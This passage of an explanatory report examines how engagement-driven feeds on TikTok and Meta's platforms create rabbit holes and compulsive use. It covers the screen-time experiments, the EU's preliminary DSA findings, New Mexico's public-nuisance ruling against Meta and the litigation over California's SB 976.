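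Viewing time can narrow a feed quickly. Suppose a student who has just been through a breakup watches sad videos for an average of 20 seconds and everything else for 10. Her feed starts with 5 sad videos in every 100 and divides each new batch among topics in proportion to the time she spent on each in the previous batch.

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sad videos | 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% | 46% | 63% |

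She hasn't liked, searched for or followed anything. If she presses "not interested" during the sixth batch and the app halves the ratio of sad videos to others, their share drops to 46%. One batch later it is back at 63%, because she still watches sad videos twice as long as the others. If the system ignored viewing time, and she liked sad videos no more often than other ones, the share would stay at 5%. Real recommenders deliberately mix topics and narrow less neatly, but the example shows why continued watching can outweigh pressing the button.

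Other features affect whether she keeps watching at all. Infinite scroll always supplies another video, so she never reaches a last page where she might stop. Autoplay starts each video as soon as it appears, and notifications bring her back after she closes the app. Each saves her only a tap or a small decision, but she would otherwise have to make that decision hundreds of times a day.

The Commission argued in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that constantly "rewarding" users with new content shifts their brains into "autopilot mode". "Autopilot mode" is a figure of speech, and long viewing isn't necessarily a sign of trouble, since people also watch good films to the end. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) suggest a more useful test in their policy brief *Digital addiction*. They call a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would prefer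 not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature that makes people want to spend more time on the app in future is merely engaging.

### Use that people would not choose in advance

The brief summarizes the experiment on screen-time limits that Brown cites, which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) first reported in *Digital Addiction*. They define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something now increases demand for it later, which can be harmless, as with reading. A self-control problem means using something more than one would have chosen beforehand.

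In 2020 about 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit formation, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the group still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. If past use had no effect on present use, the difference should have disappeared when the payments ended.

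The limits, which cut use by 22 minutes a day, were a test for self-control problems. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. The limits only restricted them, so someone who always stuck to their plans would have had no reason to pay.

The 22 minutes probably understates the long-run effect, because using less this month weakens the habit next month. In the payment experiment, about a third of the reduction remained in the first three weeks after payments ended and about a fifth in the next three. If it kept shrinking at that rate, every minute saved in one three-week period would save a total of about 0.9 minutes in later ones. By this rough calculation, a lasting cut of 22 minutes would grow to about 42. The researchers' model, which uses more of the data, gives 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the time people spent on the apps.

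The 31% is a model estimate that depends on assumptions, such as habits fading at a steady rate. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave a larger figure. The effect also varied widely, with self-control problems accounting for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. People were only partly aware of the problem. Even after a reminder of their recent use, those in the control group kept underestimating their future use by about 6 minutes a day.

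TikTok was not among the apps. The 2026 brief suggests that short-video feeds may be among the most engaging designs in social media, so the share could be higher on TikTok, but that is a guess. Participants were volunteers with an average age of 34. The surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective than if people had to find the tool in a menu.

An app can also be valuable to people who use it too much. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to its American users. But these estimates of value normally measure what an app is worth to someone while everyone else keeps using it.

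### Paying for everyone to leave

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that dropped this assumption, published in full as *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (*American Economic Review*, 2025). The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They told the students that they would later offer a randomly chosen amount, but only to those whose answers implied they would accept it. Students who exaggerated could therefore miss a deal they wanted.

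They then asked how the answer would change if other participants at the university were also asked to leave. Finally, they asked what people would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university, themselves included, to leave.

| Average for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
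| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

A student can consistently demand $55 to give up TikTok and offer $24 to get rid of it for everyone on campus, because the two answers concern different alternatives. If a campus without TikTok has a value of zero, then for a student with exactly the average answers, being on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$24. Being the only one off it is worth −$79, which is $55 lower, so she is better off joining as long as the others are on it. If everyone is in her position, they all join and end up $24 worse off than if the app had never existed, and none of them can fix this by leaving alone.

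Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Among users who wished the apps gone for themselves and their friends, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok. People who don't use an app can also suffer from it, because they miss what happens there. Including non-users raised the average amount people would pay to remove TikTok from campus to $43.

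It is less clear that most TikTok users want the app gone. Based on what they would pay, 60% placed a negative value on its existence, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it when asked directly. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Some students might also pay for a month without TikTok on their campus without wanting it gone everywhere for good. But the answers weren't just general complaints about phones, since only 5% said they would prefer a world without a maps app.

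Even a student with perfect self-control could be in this trap, and a screen-time limit wouldn't get her out. The experiment is also weak evidence about how TikTok ranks videos, because the fear of missing out depends on who else is watching. One remedy is for people to act together. Allcott and colleagues mention Wait Until 8th, an American pledge by parents not to give their children smartphones until the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only once at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed.

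### What happens when people cut down

Experiments on reduced use have found modest benefits. In the 2020 experiment, the group that received payments scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a measure of well-being. The group with limits scored 0.04 standard deviations higher, which could be due to chance. The gains came mostly from better concentration and less distraction, and neither group showed a significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Leaving Facebook or Instagram altogether produced similarly small gains.

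Participants in all of these experiments were asked to cut down while their friends carried on as usual. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right, the results could understate the benefit of everyone cutting down together. School phone restrictions come closer to testing this, and the 2026 brief cites four recent studies as evidence that they can improve students' well-being, academic results or both. But these studies didn't assign schools at random, and a phone ban removes messages, games and cameras as well as TikTok. None of this work shows how a different For You feed would affect the people who keep watching it.

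### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to manage the risks they create, though it doesn't forbid infinite scroll or ranking by viewing time. Under Article 34, a platform must assess "systemic risks", which include harm to minors and to people's mental well-being, and must consider how the design of its recommender affects these risks. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) applies these duties to feeds, where a platform has to work out how its recommender might lead someone from a first video to a harmful sequence and whether its safeguards interrupt that sequence.

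Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. TikTok announced in 2023 that Europeans who turn personalization off would see videos popular in their area and around the world.

A feed without profiling would help the student with the breakup, since it can't respond to how long she lingers on sad videos. But she would have to know about the setting and choose it, and she would lose the recommendations she likes. The duties in Articles 34 and 35 apply to the ordinary feed, which she gets by default, so they could reach far more people.

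### The findings against TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation more than two years before the November findings, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). It has dealt with each subject separately.

| Date | Subject | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding of breach |
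| December 2025 | Transparency of advertising | Closed after TikTok made binding commitments |
| February 2026 | Addictive design | Preliminary finding of breach |
| July 2026 | Safety of minors' accounts | Preliminary finding of breach |
| November 2026 | Rabbit holes | Preliminary finding of breach |

Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI and technology, gives this history in *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). As of early December, none of the three 2026 findings had led to a final decision.

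The February findings concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender. The Commission said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It also found TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to gradually disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender.

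The complaint that the tools are easy to dismiss fits the evidence from Allcott and colleagues, who tested limits that mostly could not be overridden immediately. Some participants had to wait two, five or twenty minutes before they could extend a limit. The delay may help because temptation can pass while people wait, and it still lets them change their minds. A TikTok spokesperson called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA*.

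The July findings are about privacy more than attention. In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission objected that minors can make their accounts public, which may let anyone see what they post.

The November findings are about which videos the recommender selects. The Commission's notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. Martin reports that investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including the trends "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". Officials said such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition. The Commission's concerns include sadness, anxiety, body dissatisfaction and the worsening of existing eating disorders.

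The Commission preliminarily concluded that TikTok didn't adequately assess how its recommender might lead people into rabbit holes, and that its measures against them don't work well enough. Efforts to diversify the feed leave too much similar content in it. Officials told reporters that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission attributes this to the algorithm prioritizing viewing time over the user's request to see less.

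The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok responded that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works. It said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker takes this to mean the turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, which reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. Six percent of that would be about $11 billion, but ByteDance doesn't publish its revenue, and the actual fine could be much smaller.

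The remedies would help the student in the example, whose feed narrowed only because of how long she watched. They would do less for someone who likes every weight-loss video she sees or tells the app she wants more, since a stated preference can also be harmful. The Commission's case covers both videos people don't want and videos that are bad for them, and better controls mainly solve the first problem.

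### What TikTok measured

TikTok had already identified part of the problem in its 2025 risk report, which Isola examined. TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" there for repeated videos on one theme. It acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may affect well-being even when every video follows the rules.

However, TikTok's assessment of this risk is thin. It gave one set of ratings to a broad category that also covers extended use and comparing oneself with others: medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. Readers can't tell from these ratings how likely a rabbit hole is, or whether the likelihood differs between a 14-year-old and an adult. The report also has little on how often similar videos follow a first viewing, whether they become more extreme, or whether such sequences keep people watching.

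TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that could become a problem when repeated. The report doesn't state how much repetition these models allow. As Isola points out, TikTok supports its lower rating partly with figures on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so those figures can't show whether it works. A better measure would be how many sad videos in a row people get with and without dispersion.

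### Evidence from test accounts and a withheld safeguard

Outside researchers have mostly had to use test accounts set up to behave like a certain kind of user. In two large Amnesty International studies described by Dittmer, some accounts posing as children went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, warned that risks to children on TikTok increased between 2023 and 2025. TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings, pointing to its rules and user tools.

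Test accounts are good evidence of what the feed can do, because the researchers know exactly what each account watched. But they can't show how many real teenagers have the same experience. An account that lingers on every sad video and skips everything else may behave more consistently than most people, although someone who is depressed might do much the same. Test accounts also can't show whether the videos hurt anyone, because they have no real user whose mood could be measured.

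Some evidence suggests that feeds usually change less dramatically. In the sleep-reminder experiment, which studied real users of a Chinese video platform, feeds changed only slightly on average. But most of the users in that average never received a reminder, so a few could still have had much bigger changes. Budak and colleagues' doubts about blaming algorithms are less relevant here because they mostly concern misinformation, which people may seek out for different reasons than sad videos.

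TikTok has run an experiment that could help answer the question. *Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children*, a release from the office of US Senator Marsha Blackburn, says that TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid clusters of similar content. TikTok didn't disclose that it was withholding the protection from about 10% of its American users, or roughly 15 million people. The Next Web reports that TikTok wanted to find out whether the safer feed was less addictive. Bloomberg revealed the experiment in August 2026 from a confidential company document.

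The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. According to a senators' letter published by Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, TikTok's review counted 7,563 videos he viewed in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. About 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles. The case shows that a real teenager's feed, not just a test account's, can become this concentrated. However, a single case can't establish what caused a death, and this feed lacked the safeguard that most users had.

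Fortune (2026) reported that the senators called TikTok's decision to run the experiment "depraved". Companies need control groups to learn whether a safeguard works, but TikTok told nobody, included minors and, according to the senators, was concerned with the effect on engagement. If it assigned people at random, its records could be used to measure how much dispersion changed what people watched, but it would have had to ask users about their moods to compare those too.

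Outsiders find it hard to produce anything as good. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok gives researchers inadequate access even to public data (EU Reporter, 2025). By contrast, Martin reports that the Commission itself obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. The Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests.

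### How far a duty to manage risk avoids proving harm

The Commission can establish a breach by showing that TikTok didn't properly assess a foreseeable risk, or that its safeguards don't work, without proving that For You made any particular person ill. If the law required proof of harm, a company might be safer never studying its users' night-time viewing, because there would be no results to use against it. But under Article 34, not having studied it can itself count as a failure, as the February findings show.

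The Commission still needs some reason to treat repeated sad videos as a risk, and Article 35 requires measures to be proportionate as well as effective. TikTok could argue that measures that reduce viewing time would make the feed worse for hundreds of millions of people to prevent a small harm to a few. Experiments on cutting down on social media would give this argument some support, since they found average effects of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. But those experiments involved mostly adults and tested total time on other platforms, and an average can hide serious harm to a small group. No experiment has yet compared vulnerable teenagers who get many sad videos with similar teenagers who get few, and deliberately showing them more would be unethical.

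A finding about exposure is easier to prove because a regulator can count videos without diagnosing anyone. Isola argues that the effectiveness of TikTok's measures depends on whether they reduce how often, and for how long, people get sequences of recommendations that are harmful because of their repetition. The regulator still has to decide which videos to count and how many in a row are too many, and Article 35 specifies neither. TikTok's lawyers will probably focus on this gap.

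Dittmer considers the law's attention to systemic risk its main achievement and slow enforcement its main weakness. Regulators start from a platform's own risk report and must prove that it is inadequate, without clear standards to judge it against. The Commission spent two and a half years developing its investigative methods. Dittmer would prefer binding design standards that companies must prove they meet. The Commission has proposed a bill closer to this approach for children, which would stop platforms from recommending content to them based solely on engagement signals. In the United States, New Mexico has challenged similar features in its court case against Meta.

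## New Mexico's case against Meta

On 6 August 2026, a New Mexico judge ruled that Facebook and Instagram had substantially contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards addressing the crisis and to change several features for users under 18. He also found that Meta's ranking algorithms, autoplay and infinite scroll could harm teenagers, but he refused to order any change to them. One day earlier, a federal judge in California had allowed that state to enforce a law restricting personalized feeds for minors.

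### A jury trial and a bench trial

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a jury heard the first part of the case, about what Meta had told the public about its platforms, in February and March 2026. Judge Bryan Biedscheid told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or who wouldn't have used them if they had been. The jurors found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

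Biedscheid decided the second part himself after a three-week trial in May. Torrez claimed that the platforms were a public nuisance, which New Mexico's courts define as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. Past examples include smoke from a junk yard and a sewage plant that polluted groundwater. Meta argued that its services are private and that many individual injuries don't add up to a public nuisance. Biedscheid accepted the distinction but found that the harm had spread to schools, hospitals and law enforcement, which the whole community relies on. He also cited a 1940 case in which the state's highest court treated the unskilled practice of medicine as a nuisance, which shows that a nuisance doesn't have to involve land.

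The usual remedy for a nuisance is abatement, an order to end it and deal with harm that is continuing or highly probable, whereas damages compensate for past injuries. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares the $567 million fund to paying for an environmental clean-up. The fund allots $420 million to treatment, $90 million to screening, and the rest to prevention, referrals and administration.

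The state had asked for $3.7 billion, according to *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (Salvatore, 2026). Its plan covered 15 years, but Biedscheid allowed five because a longer plan would have treated harms that don't exist yet. If the costs were spread evenly, the shorter period alone would have reduced the sum to about $1.2 billion. He also refused to fund new clinics and reduced the sum to reflect Meta's market share, without giving the percentage. The fund and the jury's penalty come to $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion according to *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (Associated Press, 2026).

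### How the judge found causation

Meta argued that many things affect teenagers' mental health and that other platforms also contribute. Biedscheid agreed with both points but held that neither was a defence. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, something can be a cause of harm in combination with other causes, as long as it is a significant link to that harm. He also relied on the rule that someone who injures an unusually fragile person is responsible for the full result. New Mexico's teenagers face more poverty and violence than many others, but Meta still has to address whatever harm its platforms add.

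On the contribution of other platforms, Biedscheid followed a California lead paint case in which the court held companies liable for a nuisance they had helped create, even though others had contributed. A 2024 survey found that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Biedscheid thought the kind of use mattered more than the amount. School officials had testified that Instagram caused them the most trouble, including bullying and fights, and he noted that Meta's platforms put unusual emphasis on personal relationships. This is a sensible reason to treat Instagram differently from YouTube, though it depends on the impressions of a few officials.

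Meta's lawyers had compared the platforms to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but may not close it or obstruct its production. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertising as its products, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. Under this comparison, a factory is responsible for its own pollution even if other factories are nearby.

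The main numerical estimates came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health science. Using a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, he estimated that 26% of young people with symptoms of depression wouldn't have them without social media. An example with invented numbers, chosen to match his estimate, shows how such a figure can arise. Suppose 60% of students use social media heavily, and 40% of heavy users have symptoms, compared with 25% of other students. Then 34% of all students have symptoms. If heavy use causes the whole gap, ending heavy use would lower the share with symptoms to 25%, preventing 9 of every 34 cases, or 26%. But unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use social media more. If that explains a third of the gap, the figure falls to 18%.

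Ward adjusted for other differences recorded in the survey, but a single survey can't show whether the symptoms or the social media use came first. His estimates also cover social media as a whole, not just Meta. In the example, a fall from 34% to 25% is a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiments in which adults left Facebook or Instagram found improvements of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Adults who give up one platform for a few weeks may benefit less than teenagers who never used any, so these smaller effects don't contradict Ward's estimates, but they are a reason to treat his percentages cautiously.

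Meta's experts testified that research hasn't definitively established that social media harms mental health. Judge Biedscheid rejected their approach as too restrictive because it didn't account for all the relevant evidence, which included testimony from clinicians and schools. A court can act without scientific certainty. His conclusion that Meta is one substantial cause among several is easier to defend than assigning it any particular percentage of the harm.

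The causal link is more direct for sexual exploitation, because Meta's recommenders introduced adults to children. In a 2019 internal test, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In 2020 an employee wrote in a chat that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.

### Meta's internal research

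Biedscheid also found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. He relied heavily on the company's own documents. A May 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals" drew on nearly 80 of Meta's studies and described approval as a "huge" reward for teenagers. It explained that emotion, novelty and reward drive teenagers' decisions, making them "very vulnerable" while the part of the brain responsible for judgment is still developing. One diagram had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent".

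A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app at hours when most people are asleep. Another, from June 2023, said that engagement influenced the ranking of teenagers' feeds especially strongly. Witnesses described an internal report from 2018 that called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like".

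These documents are good evidence of what Meta knew, but they don't measure how much harm each feature caused. The diagram comes closest, since it connects one feature to time spent. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta commonly judged changes by very short experiments. He said it could instead measure long-term value and ask users more often what they value.

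### Why he left the feed alone

Biedscheid wrote that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll make the platforms "irresistibly compelling" for many people, and that recommendations can create "harmful feedback loops". But he granted no relief concerning the design of Meta's algorithms.

One reason was that Meta was the only defendant. Its competitors use the same features, so removing the features from Facebook and Instagram alone might damage Meta unreasonably. The argument also concerns teenagers' welfare, because any who moved to TikTok would scroll through a similar feed there. It has limits, though, because Biedscheid was willing to cap teenagers' time on Meta's platforms, which could also send them to TikTok.

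He also thought that ordering Meta to change how it presents posts might violate the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to interfere with speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, a federal law, an online service can't be treated as the publisher or speaker of what other people post. Meta had argued that Section 230 blocked the whole case, but Biedscheid disagreed because the state was trying to hold Meta liable for its own design, not for users' posts. When he considered the remedy, however, he sorted the features by how closely they affected content. He thought autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations were risky to regulate because they determine how people encounter posts. Notifications and like counts seemed to him safer to regulate.

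This reasoning is stronger for recommendations than for infinite scroll. An order to change the ranking would change which posts people see. Replacing infinite scroll with a "load more" button would keep the same posts in the same order and only require users to decide whether to continue.

Biedscheid also found the state's requests about the algorithm "vague and aspirational". An order to promote well-being would be hard to enforce because nobody could easily tell whether Meta had obeyed it. More specific demands, such as the European Commission's request that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, would still raise the speech problem. Biedscheid concluded that rules for features used across the industry should come from legislatures or regulators. Torrez praised the ruling but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do, News From The States reported.

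The factory comparison worked in Meta's favour. A factory can filter its smoke without changing what it makes. But when a feed shows a teenager one sad video after another, the selection of videos is both the product and the source of the harm, so Meta can't reduce the harm without changing the selection. By treating content as a product he must not touch, Biedscheid ruled out the most direct remedy for the feedback loops he had described.

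### What Meta has to change

The order applies to Facebook and Instagram in New Mexico for five years. Its main requirements for users under 18 are as follows.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays in the school year, apart from messages from the user's connections and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
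| Time | At most 90 hours a month on both platforms combined |
| Disclosure | A weekly banner linking to safety information, and a daily information screen during a new user's first 30 days |
| Contact with adults | Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it |
| Chatbots | Meta must prevent romantic or sexualized conversations |

Biedscheid took many of these measures from Meta's own proposals. The time limit allows three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users. In New Mexico, the 1% of teenagers who spend the most time on Facebook use it for at least 4 hours and 50 minutes a day, so their use would fall considerably. The notification rule affects many more people, and Meta's own diagram suggests it should reduce use.

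The order relies mainly on disclosure to address rabbit holes, which is probably its weakest part. The screens for new users can explain what a rabbit hole is and how to reset the algorithm. But warnings did little to protect people from biased writing assistants, and a teenager who finds it hard to stop scrolling may already know the risks. The officials investigating TikTok also found that refreshing its feed helps only briefly.

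Although Biedscheid refused to regulate the algorithms, the ban on recommending minors' accounts to adults restricts what Meta's recommender may do. The ban is specific and easy to check, and it affects connections between people rather than the posts in a feed. It could prevent more serious harm than any of the limits on engagement.

All of this depends on Meta knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe. But a federal privacy law restricts collecting data from children under 13, and he thought strict checks on one company would drive users to others. He also refused to appoint a monitor, so Meta will report on its own compliance twice a year. But he ordered the company to keep its research library open and let university boards, not Meta, decide which researchers may use it. Whether the new safety features work is unresolved, according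 to Education Week (2026).

### California's law on addictive feeds

California's legislature has tried to do what Biedscheid said a court could not. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) directly restricts recommendations across the whole industry. The law defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Platforms need a parent's verified consent to provide such a feed to anyone they know is a minor. From 2027 they will also have to assess whether users are minors. Teenagers can still search for videos and see posts from accounts they have asked to follow.

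California's SB 976 regulates how platforms are designed, so the state only has to show that a platform used a minor's personal data to rank posts without a parent's consent. It doesn't have to separate Meta's contribution to any harm from TikTok's. The law also removes personalized recommendations for teenagers who aren't harmed by them, unless a parent consents.

The industry group NetChoice sued to block the law in 2024. Judge Edward Davila blocked some provisions but not the restriction on feeds. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed with him about feeds. It held that whether a feed is protected speech depends on how each company's algorithm works. Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately, with evidence about their own systems. On 5 August 2026, Davila again declined to stop California from enforcing the restriction (*Order Denying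 Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

The measures that have survived in California are almost the reverse of the ones that Biedscheid ordered.

| Measure for minors | New Mexico's order against Meta | California's SB 976 |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized recommendations | No change | Only with a parent's consent; in force |
| Time | 90 hours a month | One hour a day on an addictive feed unless a parent changes it; in force |
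| Notifications at night and in school hours | Banned | Davila blocked the rule in 2024 |
| Like counts | Hidden | The Ninth Circuit blocked the rule in 2025 |
| Disclosure | Banners, information screens and a public campaign | Davila blocked a disclosure rule in 2024 |

California's notification rule covered midnight to 6 a.m. and school hours, according to Neowin's *Huge win for California parents as Judge allows ban on "addictive feeds"*. That made it slightly narrower than New Mexico's. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit objected to the rule on like counts because it singled out particular content. Biedscheid, by contrast, saw like counts as one of the features least connected with content. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind New Mexico's courts, and a judge may have more freedom to restrict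 a company he has found liable than a legislature has to restrict a whole industry. Still, the disagreement over like counts suggests that the line between design and speech is far from settled.

### Whether a personalized feed is speech

The First Amendment protects people who compile other people's words, such as newspaper editors, if the compilation expresses something of their own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated content moderation as this kind of expression. The Court said it was not deciding whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave.

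Meta, TikTok and Google argue that their feeds convey a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Their employees choose their algorithms' goals, and the companies say that moderation and personalization are too intertwined to separate. They add that minors have a right to receive information, and that search is a poor substitute for recommendations on a site as large as YouTube, which hosts 20 billion videos. Clay Calvert sides with the companies in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026), where he calls the ruling a blow to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently.

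Davila thinks the two steps can be separated. When a company bans hate speech, people have written a rule that reflects a moral judgment. But software recommends cat videos because it predicts that this user will watch them, without anyone at the company deciding that cats are good. He therefore called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He also pointed out that SB 976 doesn't require platforms to carry any message or stop them from removing posts, and that minors can still search for what they want.

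The companies are right that people can't search for something they don't know exists, but California also lets them follow accounts or ask a parent. The stronger objection to Davila's reasoning is that a feed reflects its users poorly, because its order also depends on weights the company chooses. X's algorithmic feed also seems to have changed some users' political opinions.

That doesn't prove that the feed is speech. A decision to give replies ten times the weight of likes affects what people see without expressing a view about any particular post. Davila could have dropped the mirror comparison and still concluded that ranking by predicted engagement isn't expression. But under his test, a feed designed to promote the company owner's political views would have a better claim to protection than one designed only to maximize viewing time, so the most intentional kind of influence could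 be the hardest to regulate.

The companies' two main defences, Section 230 and the First Amendment, are also in tension. In 2024 a federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl after TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. It held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230, which covers only other people's content, didn't protect the company from certain claims. Davila held that the feeds in his case weren't expressive, so the First Amendment didn't protect them. The companies lose one defence under either view. If higher courts accepted Davila's, companies could still argue that Section 230 covers a feed that only passes along other people's posts.

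### Appeals and other verdicts

Davila's ruling is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could change the result. On 21 August he refused to suspend the restriction during an appeal because the companies hadn't shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block the restriction. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that in October California urged the court to uphold it, arguing that personalized feeds are habit-forming and harm children.

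Meta also plans to appeal the New Mexico ruling, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Meta to appeal $567M ruling in New Mexico child mental health case*. If it posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeal ends. Before the second trial, Meta's lawyers had argued that building separate apps for New Mexico would make no economic or engineering sense, and Meta threatened to withdraw from the state (Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico* quotes the filing). Biedscheid's order requires much less than the state wanted, which makes that threat less plausible. On appeal, Meta's best arguments may be that harm from a lawful online service shouldn't count as a public nuisance, and that Ward's estimates don't isolate Meta's contribution.

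Individuals can also win such cases. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found against Meta and YouTube in a lawsuit by a 20-year-old woman who accused them of deliberately hooking her as a child, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta is appealing, and said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. In August the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 addiction lawsuits continue but did not decide how far Section 230 applies to them, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026). These lawsuits could make engagement features expensive even if no court orders a company to remove them.

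The largest award against Meta has little to do with feeds. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that in October another New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations, which at $5,000 each would have come to about $219 billion. Legal experts cited in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) said that Meta has a strong basis for seeking a reduction. The award as ordered is 44 times the abatement fund, and a company can avoid this kind of penalty by describing its platforms accurately, without changing how it ranks posts.

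## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI and its proposed design rules

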